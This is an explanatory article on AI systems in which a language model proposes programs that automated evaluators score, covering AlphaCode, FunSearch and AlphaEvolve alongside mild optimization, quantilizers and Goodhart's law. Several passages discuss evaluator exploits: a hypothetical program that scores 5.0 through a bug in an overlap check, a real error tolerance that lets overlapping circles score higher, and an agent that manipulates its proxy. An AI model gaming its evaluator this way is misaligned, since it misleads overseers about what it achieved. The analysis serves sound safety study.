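# Language-model proposals filtered by automated evaluators: AlphaCode, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the limits of mild optimization

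## Proposers, evaluators and the idea of mild optimization

In some AI systems, a language model writes many candidate programs, ordinary code runs and scores each one, and the system keeps the best. The best-known examples come from Google DeepMind. AlphaCode (2022) solved programming-contest problems, and FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) found mathematical constructions better than any previously known. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports, among other results, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

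Some researchers hope to keep powerful AI systems safe by making sure they never optimize very hard, an idea known as mild optimization. In these searches, each candidate is a fairly ordinary piece of code that a programmer might have written, yet the final result can be something specialists had missed for decades. It is not obvious whether a long chain of such ordinary steps counts as mild optimization.

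### The proposer

The language model in such a system is the *proposer*. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text gives the probability of that text, so the model defines a probability distribution over all texts, including source code. The *proposal distribution* is the proposer's probability distribution over possible outputs for a particular prompt.

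Sampling a program from the model means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the program ends. Most samples from the same prompt are different programs, though many differ only slightly.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature T, the computer raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they total 1 again. Suppose the model gives one token a 90% chance and the only other token 10%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 99 to 1, and at temperature 2 it becomes 75 to 25. At temperatures near zero, a thousand samples are all more or less the same program, which is useless for a search. Very high temperatures mostly produce code that does not run.

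### The evaluator, and why checking is easier than solving

The *evaluator* is a program that runs a candidate and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. People write it, usually before the search starts. In AlphaEvolve, it is a function that turns a solution into one or more numbers. Novikov and colleagues note that this function is typically very simple for mathematical problems. It can be simple because many problems are far easier to check than to solve.

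Circle packing is a good example. The task is to place 26 circles of any sizes inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A solution is a list of 78 numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. Checking it takes school geometry. Each circle must keep its centre at least one radius away from all four walls, which makes 104 comparisons. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, the distance between the centres must be at least the sum of the two radii:

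(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

If every comparison holds, the score is the sum of the radii. A laptop does all this in a fraction of a second.

Finding a good list is harder, because it is difficult to decide where to put the centres. Once they are in place, a computer can quickly find the best radii by solving a linear program. For large numbers of circles, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes many local optima, arrangements in which every small shift lowers the total although a quite different arrangement would beat it. A search that only makes small improvements gets stuck in one of these. The record for 26 circles stood at 2.634 until AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives 2.63598 for a later system, ShinkaEvolve. How hard the problem is also depends on the tools available. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*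 (2026) points out that general-purpose solvers now often handle problems of this broad type, sometimes with a proof that no better solution exists.

Google's tutorial for AlphaEvolve uses this same problem. The proposer may rewrite only the code between two markers. The scoring code lies outside them, so no candidate can edit it. The evaluator gives any packing with overlapping or protruding circles a score of minus infinity and returns a short explanation of the fault, which goes into later prompts. Early candidates typically score between 0.8 and 1.0, far below the record.

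The circle-packing problem also shows how strongly the prompt affects which programs a model proposes. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to place each circle explicitly and not to write an iterative search. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt instead steers the model towards numerical optimization routines. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve three times with that default prompt and three times with a bare one. It reached its record packing in all three runs with the default prompt's expert hints and in one of the three without them. Six runs is a small sample, but the model and scoring were the same throughout, so the hints probably made good programs more likely.

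A search is *open-ended* if the quality of its results has no ceiling fixed in advance. Circle packing is not open-ended in this sense. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum for 26 circles cannot exceed √(26/π), about 2.88. Gideoni and colleagues see a further limit in existing systems, whose open-endedness they call "confined" because people choose how to formulate the problem and the search explores only the solutions that formulation allows.

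### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In circle packing, the score is almost exactly what people want, but because computers round numbers, some evaluators allow tiny overlaps. According to *ThetaEvolve*, the open-source system OpenEvolve allows an error of one millionth in each check, while AlphaEvolve allows none. A program can use this tolerance to score slightly higher with circles that overlap. This is easy to fix. Shrinking every radius by one millionth makes the packing valid again and lowers the score by a total of 0.000026, less than the margin between the last two records.

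Most goals can't be checked this well, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the goal, such as test results for a student's understanding. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the goal when someone optimizes the proxy hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the example of a paperclip factory in *Another view of quantilizers*. Among ordinary factories, higher output tends to go with more value to the owner. But a factory with extremely high output is probably bad for its owner, because it sacrifices other things the owner values to make paperclips. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, distinguishes four forms of the law and argues that they tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. In the first, the top scorer is partly just the luckiest.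 In the second, raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal, because the two were correlated only through a shared cause. In the third, extreme scores fall outside the range in which the proxy worked. In the fourth, an agent with its own aims deliberately manipulates the proxy.

### Mild optimization

If failures grow with the strength of optimization, an obvious remedy is to optimize less. *Mild optimization* means choosing options that are good enough and fairly typical, instead of the highest-scoring option available. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose job is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer keeps raising the probability that at least one car is pink, from 0.999 to 0.9999 and onwards, regardless of the harm to everything else. Mildness is attractive for safety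 because nobody expects to specify an AI's goals without error, and a small flaw in the goal may do little harm under mild optimization but a great deal under strong optimization. Arbital still treats mildness as a fallback and warns against using it as a reason to tolerate known flaws.

Mild optimization is hard to define precisely. The natural first attempt is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, but this rule only permits mild behaviour and doesn't require it. A plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes, however extreme its methods, and so does a plan to build a second AI that maximizes.

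Taylor's answer was the *quantilizer*, which she set out in a paper for a 2016 workshop, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization". A quantilizer needs a score, a fraction q, and a base distribution, meaning a set of probabilities over actions that people have some reason to trust. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The quantilizer ranks all actions by score and keeps the top ones until their base probabilities add up to q. From these it picks at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. An action a that makes the cut therefore has probability

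p(a) = γ(a) / q

where γ(a) is its base probability, and every other action has probability zero. (An action that straddles the cut keeps only the part of its probability that fits.) With q = 1 this is plain imitation of the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero it approaches maximization.

Some invented numbers show what the rule does. Take a proposer that writes circle-packing programs, and an evaluator with a bug in its overlap check. Of the programs, 60% crash and score 0, 30% place the circles in neat rows and score 2.0, and 9.9% use a numerical optimizer and score 2.6. The remaining 0.1% happen to trigger the bug and score 5.0 with a worthless heap of overlapping circles. Such a candidate is an *evaluator exploit*: it scores well through a flaw in the evaluator, without solving the intended problem. A maximizer with access to all these programs picks the exploit every time. The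 quantilizer's behaviour depends on q:

| q | Chance of picking the exploit | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.62 | 2.57 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.84 | 2.34 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 5.00 | 0 |

The score rises all the way down the table, so someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop. The real value, which counts the exploit as zero, peaks at q = 0.1 and then falls. The last two columns illustrate Goodhart's law and the case for stopping early.

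The chance of choosing the exploit grows tenfold each time q falls tenfold. It can never grow faster than that, so Taylor can guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The post *when to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing also gives the highest expected score possible if no action may become more than a fixed number of times more likely than it was under the base distribution.

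A quantilizer also handles the plan of building a maximizer better than a threshold rule, which does nothing to rule that plan out. If the base distribution makes the plan very improbable, a quantilizer will rarely choose it. This protection depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to drawing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. MIRI's announcement acknowledges this dependence and adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where one choice follows another.

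### From a mild step to a whole search

A language model looks like a ready-made base distribution, because it learned from code that people wrote and most of what it proposes is unremarkable. Drawing n programs from one prompt and keeping the best also resembles using a quantilizer with q near 1/n. One might therefore expect a search built from these parts to be mild too.

Drawing proposals from a trusted distribution may not keep the whole search mild, for two reasons. First, when a system puts its past winners into the next prompt, the proposal distribution shifts, and after fifty rounds the proposer may be drawing from a distribution that nobody ever had grounds to trust. Second, an ordinary-looking program can itself do a lot of optimizing when it runs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how a single call to the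 language model in AlphaEvolve can yield a program that explores millions of candidate constructions on its own. Programmers write optimization routines every day, so such a program is not unusual under a base distribution learned from their code.

That question becomes harder with each of the three DeepMind systems. AlphaCode samples a very large number of programs for one contest problem and filters them in a single round. FunSearch runs an *evolutionary loop* of many rounds, in which earlier high-scoring programs go into the prompt for new ones. AlphaEvolve also runs many rounds, but in much of its mathematical work the candidates are *search programs*, which themselves look for a solution when the evaluator runs them.

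## One round of sampling and filtering: AlphaCode

Codeforces, a website for programming contests, gives contestants a set of problems and a few hours to write programs that solve them. A server runs each program on tests the contestants can't see, and accepts it only if it passes all of them within the time and memory limits. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) described the first AI system that could compete with the human contestants.

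One Codeforces problem, Backspace, illustrates the task. The program receives two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right, but may press backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program has to decide whether t can be the result. The strings can be 100,000 letters long, so trying every combination of keys would take too long. AlphaCode's solution works backwards from the ends of the strings. Where the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. Where they differ, it removes from s both the letter that the backspace replaced and the letter that the backspace deleted.

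### From a problem statement to ten submissions

AlphaCode's proposer began as a language model trained on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub. Li and colleagues built it in several sizes, the largest with 41 billion parameters, and then trained it further on 13,328 old contest problems and people's attempts at them, with each attempt labelled correct or incorrect. For new problems, the prompt always labelled the solution to be written as correct. In a smaller model, this labelling and a related training task raised the share of problems solved from 6.8% to 10.6% with a thousand samples per problem.

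For each new problem, the system drew up to a million programs by *independent sampling*, meaning that no sample depended on any other. To keep the samples varied, Li and colleagues asked for half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts. The random tags slightly lowered the smaller model's solve rate at a thousand samples per problem and seem to have raised it a little at a hundred thousand. This makes sense because a wrong tag hurts an individual sample, but a large batch benefits from covering more approaches.

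Every problem statement includes a few example inputs with their correct outputs. The evaluator then ran each program on those inputs and discarded the programs that failed. For the largest model, 0.73% of programs passed on average, and on about 8% of the problems, none of a million programs did.

Filtering could still leave tens of thousands of programs for a single problem, some of them wrong in ways the examples didn't reveal, and the system was limited to ten submissions. Many of the remaining programs were also the same except for small differences in how they were written. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write new test inputs. Nobody knew the correct outputs for these inputs, but they could still be used to compare programs. Programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into the same cluster. The system then submitted one program from each cluster, starting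 with the largest. This order worked best in their experiments, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike and fall into the same cluster, while incorrect ones are spread across many.

Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, a little below the middle of the field. Its rank in individual contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%, and it mostly solved the easier problems. Removing the limit of ten submissions improved its average rank only to the top 48.8%, and raised the number of submissions per solved problem from 2.4 to 28.8.

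The solve rate rose slowly with more samples. On a separate set of 117 problems, the largest model with clustering solved 21.0% with a thousand samples per problem and 34.2% with a million. Each tenfold increase in samples added very roughly the same number of percentage points.

### AlphaCode 2 and the contests since

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor with much the same structure. Several fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro, a much stronger model than AlphaCode's, generated the samples. The filter removed about 95% of them, leaving about 50,000 per problem. The system kept the ten largest clusters of the remaining programs, and another fine-tuned Gemini model picked the most promising program from each.

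On 77 problems from twelve recent contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, against 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants. It needed only about a hundred samples per problem to match what AlphaCode did with a million.

Newer systems have surpassed both. In July 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that it solved two problems that none of the twelve human finalists, who were among the best in the world, solved. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs the contest problems in *LiveCodeBench* on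 new models, because the best ones already get about 90% of them right.

Some of the strongest systems still sample and cluster much as AlphaCode did, with far fewer samples. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran an NVIDIA system on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, under the contestants' limits on time and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. Their general method draws up to 200 programs, groups them by behaviour, submits ten, and repeats this for up to five rounds. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had already reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with mass sampling and clustering. *Nemotron-Cascade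 2* (2026) reports solving ten of the twelve problems from the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, with up to a thousand samples per problem.

Other systems do most of the trying and checking inside a single answer. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at those same finals, eleven of them on its first submission. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that it used no special machinery for the contest. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), shows how this became possible. The company's system for the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi, relied on human-designed clustering and selection rules. Its later model o3 scored higher on the same problems without them. During reinforcement learning, o3 had begun to write slow but simple brute-force programs and check its answers against their output.

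A Chinese article, 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), gives a recent example. Its testers gave three models a five-day-old Codeforces problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved, after almost 110 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each produced a program on the first try in about 15 minutes, and both programs agreed with a brute-force solver on ten thousand small cases. Claude Opus 5.5, which the testers gave no tools, wrote no solution. Its response ended with a command that would have built a brute-force program to test its guess.

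A single quick answer can still be poor. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), GPT-5.5 got one attempt per prompt at medium reasoning effort and scored below the average IOI contestant on most tasks. The contestants had five hours for three tasks and could submit up to fifty times on each.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each sample has probability p of solving the problem, independently of the others. The chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

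1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is one in a million and k is a million, this comes to about 63%. A hundred thousand samples would give less than 10%, and three million would give 95%. So for any one problem, the outcome goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success over a fairly narrow range of sample sizes, centered near 1/p.

AlphaCode's solve rate instead rises slowly and steadily because it is an average over problems of very unequal difficulty. For example, a single sample might succeed with probability one in ten on the first of ten problems, one in a hundred on the second, and so on down to one in ten billion on the last. A thousand samples per problem would then solve 2.7 problems on average, ten thousand would solve 3.7, and a million would solve 5.7. Each tenfold increase in samples solves about one more problem, so the solve rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the number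 of samples. Real problems aren't spread out so evenly, but the solve rate still rises this way if their difficulties are spread over many orders of magnitude.

The formula also implies that if training makes success ten times more likely on every problem, the system needs only a tenth of the samples for the same result. In addition, Li and colleagues found that their larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. They concluded that improving the model was an effective way to counter the rapid growth in the number of samples needed.

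### Selection measured in bits

*Optimization strength*, as a quantity, is how far selection moves the final output from what the proposer would have produced unselected. The simplest case is a pass/fail evaluator. Suppose it passes a fraction p of everything the proposer writes, and the system picks at random among the passes. Each passing program has then become 1/p times more likely than it was before. Counting this in doublings gives the strength in bits:

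log₂(1/p)

A filter that passes half of all programs applies one bit of selection, and one that passes one program in 1,024 applies ten.

On the problems that AlphaCode's largest model solved, 1.47% of its samples passed the example tests, which is about 6 bits of selection. A million samples would leave 14,700 programs, and picking one of them can add at most another 14 bits. Going from a million samples to one accepted program is therefore at most 20 bits of selection, and less if many of the 14,700 were correct anyway.

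When the evaluator returns a score instead of a verdict, a system can use *best-of-n selection*: draw n candidates and keep the one that scores highest. To work out its strength, rank everything the proposer might write from the worst (0) to the best (1), so that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n samples lands below a given rank u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. It follows that selection has multiplied the chance of an output at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The strength is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n actually returns, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

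∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For n = 1,000,000, the formula gives 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence never exceeds this number and can be smaller. The derivation above assumes that no two outputs tie and that each output has negligible probability, and real systems break both assumptions. If a proposer writes the same program every time, even a million samples provide no selection. With a pass/fail evaluator, once the batch is nearly certain to contain a pass, drawing more samples does not increase selection beyond log₂(1/p) bits.

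The table shows this ceiling, the chance of finding a one-in-a-million program, and the solve rates that Li and colleagues measured for their largest model with clustering.

| Samples per problem | Ceiling for best-of-n | Chance of a one-in-a-million success | AlphaCode's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 0.1% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 11.8 bits | 1.0% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 15.2 bits | 9.5% | 31.8% |
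| 1,000,000 | 18.5 bits | 63% | 34.2% |

Strength grows only with the logarithm of n because each extra bit means hitting a target half as large, which takes twice as many samples. By this measure, brute-force sampling is a slow way to optimize. Starting from a million samples, adding one bit takes two million, and adding twenty bits takes about a trillion.

The measure depends on the direction of the comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same ceiling by another route and also gives one for the reverse divergence, which averages over what the proposer normally writes. That ceiling is n − 1 − ln n, or almost a million nats for a million samples. The reverse figure is this large because best-of-n almost never returns the proposer's ordinary output, while the usual figure stays small because everything best-of-n returns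 is something the proposer could have written.

A single round of sampling and filtering can only return a program that appears among its n samples, whether it chooses using AlphaCode's clusters or any other method. The chance that a particular program appears is at most n times its chance in a single draw. So if the proposer would write a program once in 10³⁰ samples, a million samples followed by the best possible filter would return it at most once in 10²⁴ runs.

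"Never write" here has to refer to the total probability of all the programs that would do the job, including those that differ only in their variable names, because almost any exact program text is extremely improbable. If a program has 200 tokens and the model gave each of them a 50% chance, the probability of that exact text is about one in 10⁶⁰, and AlphaCode routinely wrote programs that improbable. A filter can find an unusual method if the proposer uses it in some form once in a million tries, but not if the method needs an idea that practically never appears in the proposer's samples.

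The same limit means that the expected cost of best-of-n is at most n times that of one unselected sample, a version of the guarantee Taylor proved for quantilizers. This guarantee is weak for a million samples, because a harmful program that the model would write once in a billion samples could be selected as often as once in a thousand runs.

Bits of selection are also a poor guide to how good the result is, since they measure distance from one particular proposer. AlphaCode 2 matched its predecessor with a ten-thousandth of the samples, so its better proposer replaced about 13 bits of selection. Ficek and colleagues showed the same thing on a smaller scale when they trained a small model on contest problems and tested it on the 2025 IOI. The trained model scored 291 points on average with a single sample per problem. The untrained model scored 272, even with 200 samples and counting the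 best result on each part of each problem. Judged only by the amount of selection, the trained model's single sample would count as very mild optimization, although it gave the better result.

### Sampling without a reliable evaluator

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling beyond programming contests. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, and found that it often grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, much like AlphaCode's solve rate. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one sample per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

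Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the sampled answers is correct, but someone still has to find that answer to benefit from it. Where a program can check the answers, as with code and formal proofs, higher coverage directly improves results. Brown and colleagues found that where no such check exists, the usual substitutes stop improving after a few hundred samples: majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is.

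Voting stops improving because more samples only give a better estimate of which answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, a larger vote is more likely to select it.

A filter that lets some wrong programs through has a similar problem. Suppose one sample in 100,000 is correct, and one in a hundred is wrong but passes. Then about one survivor in a thousand is correct, whether the system draws a million samples or a billion. Ten submissions picked at random from the survivors have about a 1% chance of including a correct program. Extra samples make it more likely that at least one survivor is correct, but they don't improve the odds of picking it. To do better, the system needs more information about the survivors, which AlphaCode got by clustering them.

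Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the ten submissions. When they picked at random without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat however many samples the model drew, because a larger pool doesn't improve a random ten. Filtering with the example tests made the rate rise with the number of samples, and clustering raised it further. The rate was still far below that of perfect selection, which counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, so on many problems AlphaCode had written a correct program but failed to pick it.

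Google DeepMind found that AlphaCode 2 scored above the 90th percentile, up from the 85th, when human programmers specified extra properties for filtering its samples.

The gap remained in 2026. On the 2025 IOI problems, the small trained model of Ficek and colleagues scored 461 points when the evaluation could take the best of 200 samples, but 361 when the system had to choose ten of up to 200 by their behaviour, before seeing any scores. Their larger model scored 505 and 344 under the same two conditions. Four more rounds, in which each new prompt included earlier programs and their scores, raised the two models' scores to 468 and 502.

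## Many rounds of selection: FunSearch

AlphaCode drew all its samples for a problem in one round, so no program could build on another. FunSearch puts its best programs back into the prompt, and a language model writes new versions of them, for about a million samples in all. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used it to improve on the best known results for several open problems in mathematics, as reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The model was Codey, a fast code-writing model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and it had no extra training for these problems.

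### Cap sets and a greedy skeleton

The best-known of these results concerns cap sets. A *cap set* is a collection of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero. Addition is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three different vectors add up to zero exactly when, in every position, their entries are either all the same or all different. Geometrically, this means they lie on a line. For n = 4, the vectors correspond to the 81 cards of the game SET, and a cap set is a group of cards that contains no "set". The largest such group has 20 cards.

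Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and no computer could try every way of choosing among them.

People wrote most of the program that builds the cap sets. The proposer may rewrite only one short function, which takes a vector and returns a number, its priority. The fixed part, the *skeleton*, starts with an empty set and the priority of each vector. It repeatedly adds the vector with the highest priority, skipping any that would complete a line with two vectors already in the set. It breaks ties by taking the first vector in numerical order. The evaluator's score is the number of vectors in the finished set.

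At the start, this function returns zero for every vector, so the skeleton goes through the vectors in numerical order and keeps exactly those made of 0s and 1s. It skips every vector that contains a 2 because two earlier vectors lie on a line with it, one with 0s in place of the 2s and one with 1s. The result is a cap set of size 2ⁿ, or 8 vectors in dimension 3 and 256 in dimension 8.

A small change to the function can improve the result. In dimension 3, suppose it returns 1 for each vector (x, y, z) with z = x² + y² modulo 3, and 0 for all others. Nine vectors satisfy this equation and no three of them lie on a line, so the skeleton takes all nine, the most possible in dimension 3. The function that FunSearch evolved for dimension 9 is longer, but it also uses squares and products modulo 3.

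Omar Fawzi, one of the system's co-developers, points out in the slides *FunSearch* (2026) that the skeleton guarantees a valid cap set however poor the priorities are. A bad priority function therefore gets a low score instead of an invalid result, and a slightly better one can score slightly higher.

### The evolutionary loop

Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one named priority_v0 and the other priority_v1, followed by the opening line of priority_v2, which the proposer completes. Since the prompt looks like a file in which someone has been improving a function, a natural continuation is another attempt at improvement.

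The system draws four samples from each prompt. For cap sets, it discards functions that crash, take longer than 30 seconds or need more than two gigabytes of memory. It stores the rest in a database with their scores.

The database is divided into ten populations, or *islands*, which start with the same function and evolve separately. Both functions in a prompt come from one island, and the new function goes back to it. Every four hours, the system erases the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. An island can get stuck when its functions all follow one approach that small changes can't improve, and the resets move effort from such islands to more promising ones. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, calls this a brute-force way to maintain diversity when a single score is the only feedback.

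Within an island, the system strongly favours high scores. It groups functions that have the same scores and picks a group with probability proportional to

e^(s/T)

where s is the group's score and T is a temperature that never exceeds 0.1. With the settings in the paper's supplement, one extra point makes a group at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely to supply an example for the next prompt. The choice is therefore almost greedy, and much of the variety must come from keeping the islands apart. Within a group, the system favours shorter functions.

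One experiment with two million samples took two days, and the supplement estimates its cost at $800 to $1,400. Such searches have since become much cheaper. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) reports that its search cost about $10 and that occasionally using larger models brought no noticeable improvement.

### The new cap sets

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8, up from the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

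Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tried to understand the set. They noticed that the first 128 vectors the skeleton had added were exactly half of all the vectors without zeros. The evolved function compared entries at mirrored positions, which suggested a rule for choosing this half: at least two of three mirrored pairs must match. They worked out similar rules for the other 384 vectors and arrived at a short explicit construction. It resembled the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in dimension 6, which mathematicians have known since the 1970s.

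Holden (2026), in *Large caps in 𝔽₃⁹ and 𝔽₃¹¹*, made this connection exact. Holden describes a general procedure that replaces two of a cap set's coordinates with four, and shows that it turns the Hill cap into FunSearch's cap set, up to a change of coordinates. Applying the procedure to a 236-vector cap set from 1994 gives 1,104 vectors in dimension 9, which beats the previous record of 1,082 that FunSearch had matched. In dimension 8, FunSearch's 512 was still the record in November 2026.

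Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the largest size grows with the dimension. If cₙ is the largest size in dimension n, the *capacity* is the number that cₙ^(1/n) approaches as n grows. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another produces a new cap set. Copies of any cap set can therefore be combined indefinitely, which gives a lower bound on the capacity. But the bound from the 512-vector set is 512^(1/8), about 2.18, which is weaker than the 2.20 from the Hill cap.

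Better bounds come from *admissible sets*, collections of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into much larger ones. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), Edel used them to prove a lower bound of 2.2173 in 2004. Tyrrell later raised it to 2.2180 by searching for admissible sets with a SAT solver, a general-purpose program for solving logical constraints.

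FunSearch looked for admissible sets as it had for cap sets, by evolving a priority function. In three of five runs it found a complete set of 792 vectors in dimension 12, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the code and saw that the function used each coordinate's position only through its remainder on division by 4, and looked up entries four or eight places apart. In effect, it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. To make the pattern easier to see, the researchers evolved the function further with a score that slightly rewarded clearer priorities. They then confirmed that rotating the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged.

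Fewer than 1% of complete admissible sets of this kind have that symmetry, yet all three successful runs had found symmetric ones. The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist and wrote a new skeleton that builds only symmetric sets. The much smaller search space let FunSearch work in dimension 24, where it found a set of 237,984 vectors that raised the bound to 2.2202. All 15 runs on admissible sets, across the various dimensions, improved on Tyrrell's bound.

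The best known upper bound is about 2.756, so the true value is still very uncertain. Another program-search system, *X-evolve* (2025), raised the lower bound only to 2.2203. New constructions raised it much more in 2026. Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175 in September, and in November *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) proved that the capacity exceeds 2.2292. Lu's improvement on FunSearch's bound is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement on Tyrrell's.

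FunSearch could handle such large sets because it searched for programs that generate them. The set in dimension 24 is a list of more than 200,000 vectors, but its priority function takes only a few lines. The SAT solver has to determine individually whether each vector belongs in the set. In the researchers' comparison, it failed on the set in dimension 12, even with constraints that Tyrrell had designed by hand.

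### Bin packing

FunSearch also produced rules for *online bin packing*, where the aim is to fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. The items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores the bins, and each item goes into the bin with the highest score.

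On a standard benchmark with 1,000 items per problem, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more. With 100,000 items drawn from a Weibull distribution instead, the excess was 3.79% for best fit and 0.03% for FunSearch's rule. All ten repeat runs on Weibull data produced a rule that beat best fit.

The benchmark's items range in size from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) found that on this benchmark, FunSearch's rule puts each item in a bin where it would leave at most 7 units free. If there is none, the rule uses the first bin that would still have more than 21 units free. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the fullest bin with room for it has 75 units left. Best fit puts the item there and leaves a gap of 15, which no later item can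 fill because none is smaller than 20. FunSearch's rule avoids such gaps. This helps only if many more items are coming, and with fewer than 90 items best fit does better on average.

The evaluator measured performance on only one kind of data at a time, and the rules turned out to be specialized. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested them on 6,064 problems from twelve collections. Best fit came first overall and FunSearch's benchmark rule second, while its rule for Weibull data was the worst of the ten rules they tested on every collection. Herrmann and Pallez also designed a simpler rule, with two adjustable numbers, that did better than FunSearch's on the original data. They found no earlier research on these distributions, so best fit was a weaker baseline than it seemed.

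### Why feeding results back saves so many samples

A simple model shows how many samples a loop like FunSearch's can save. Suppose a solution needs ten edits to a starting program, in a fixed order. Each sample has a 1-in-100 chance of making the next edit correctly, and otherwise spoils the program. With independent sampling, a single sample has to get all ten edits right, which happens with probability (1/100)¹⁰. Finding the solution would take about 10²⁰ samples, or more than 3,000 years at a billion samples per second.

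Now suppose that the score rises after each correct edit, and that the system puts the improved program into the next prompt. The first edit takes about 100 samples on average. The search then has that edit for good and needs about 100 more samples for the second. All ten take about 1,000. If the edits have different probabilities p₁ to p₁₀, independent sampling needs on average

(1/p₁) × (1/p₂) × … × (1/p₁₀)

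samples, while the loop needs only

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₁₀

The loop turns a product into a sum.

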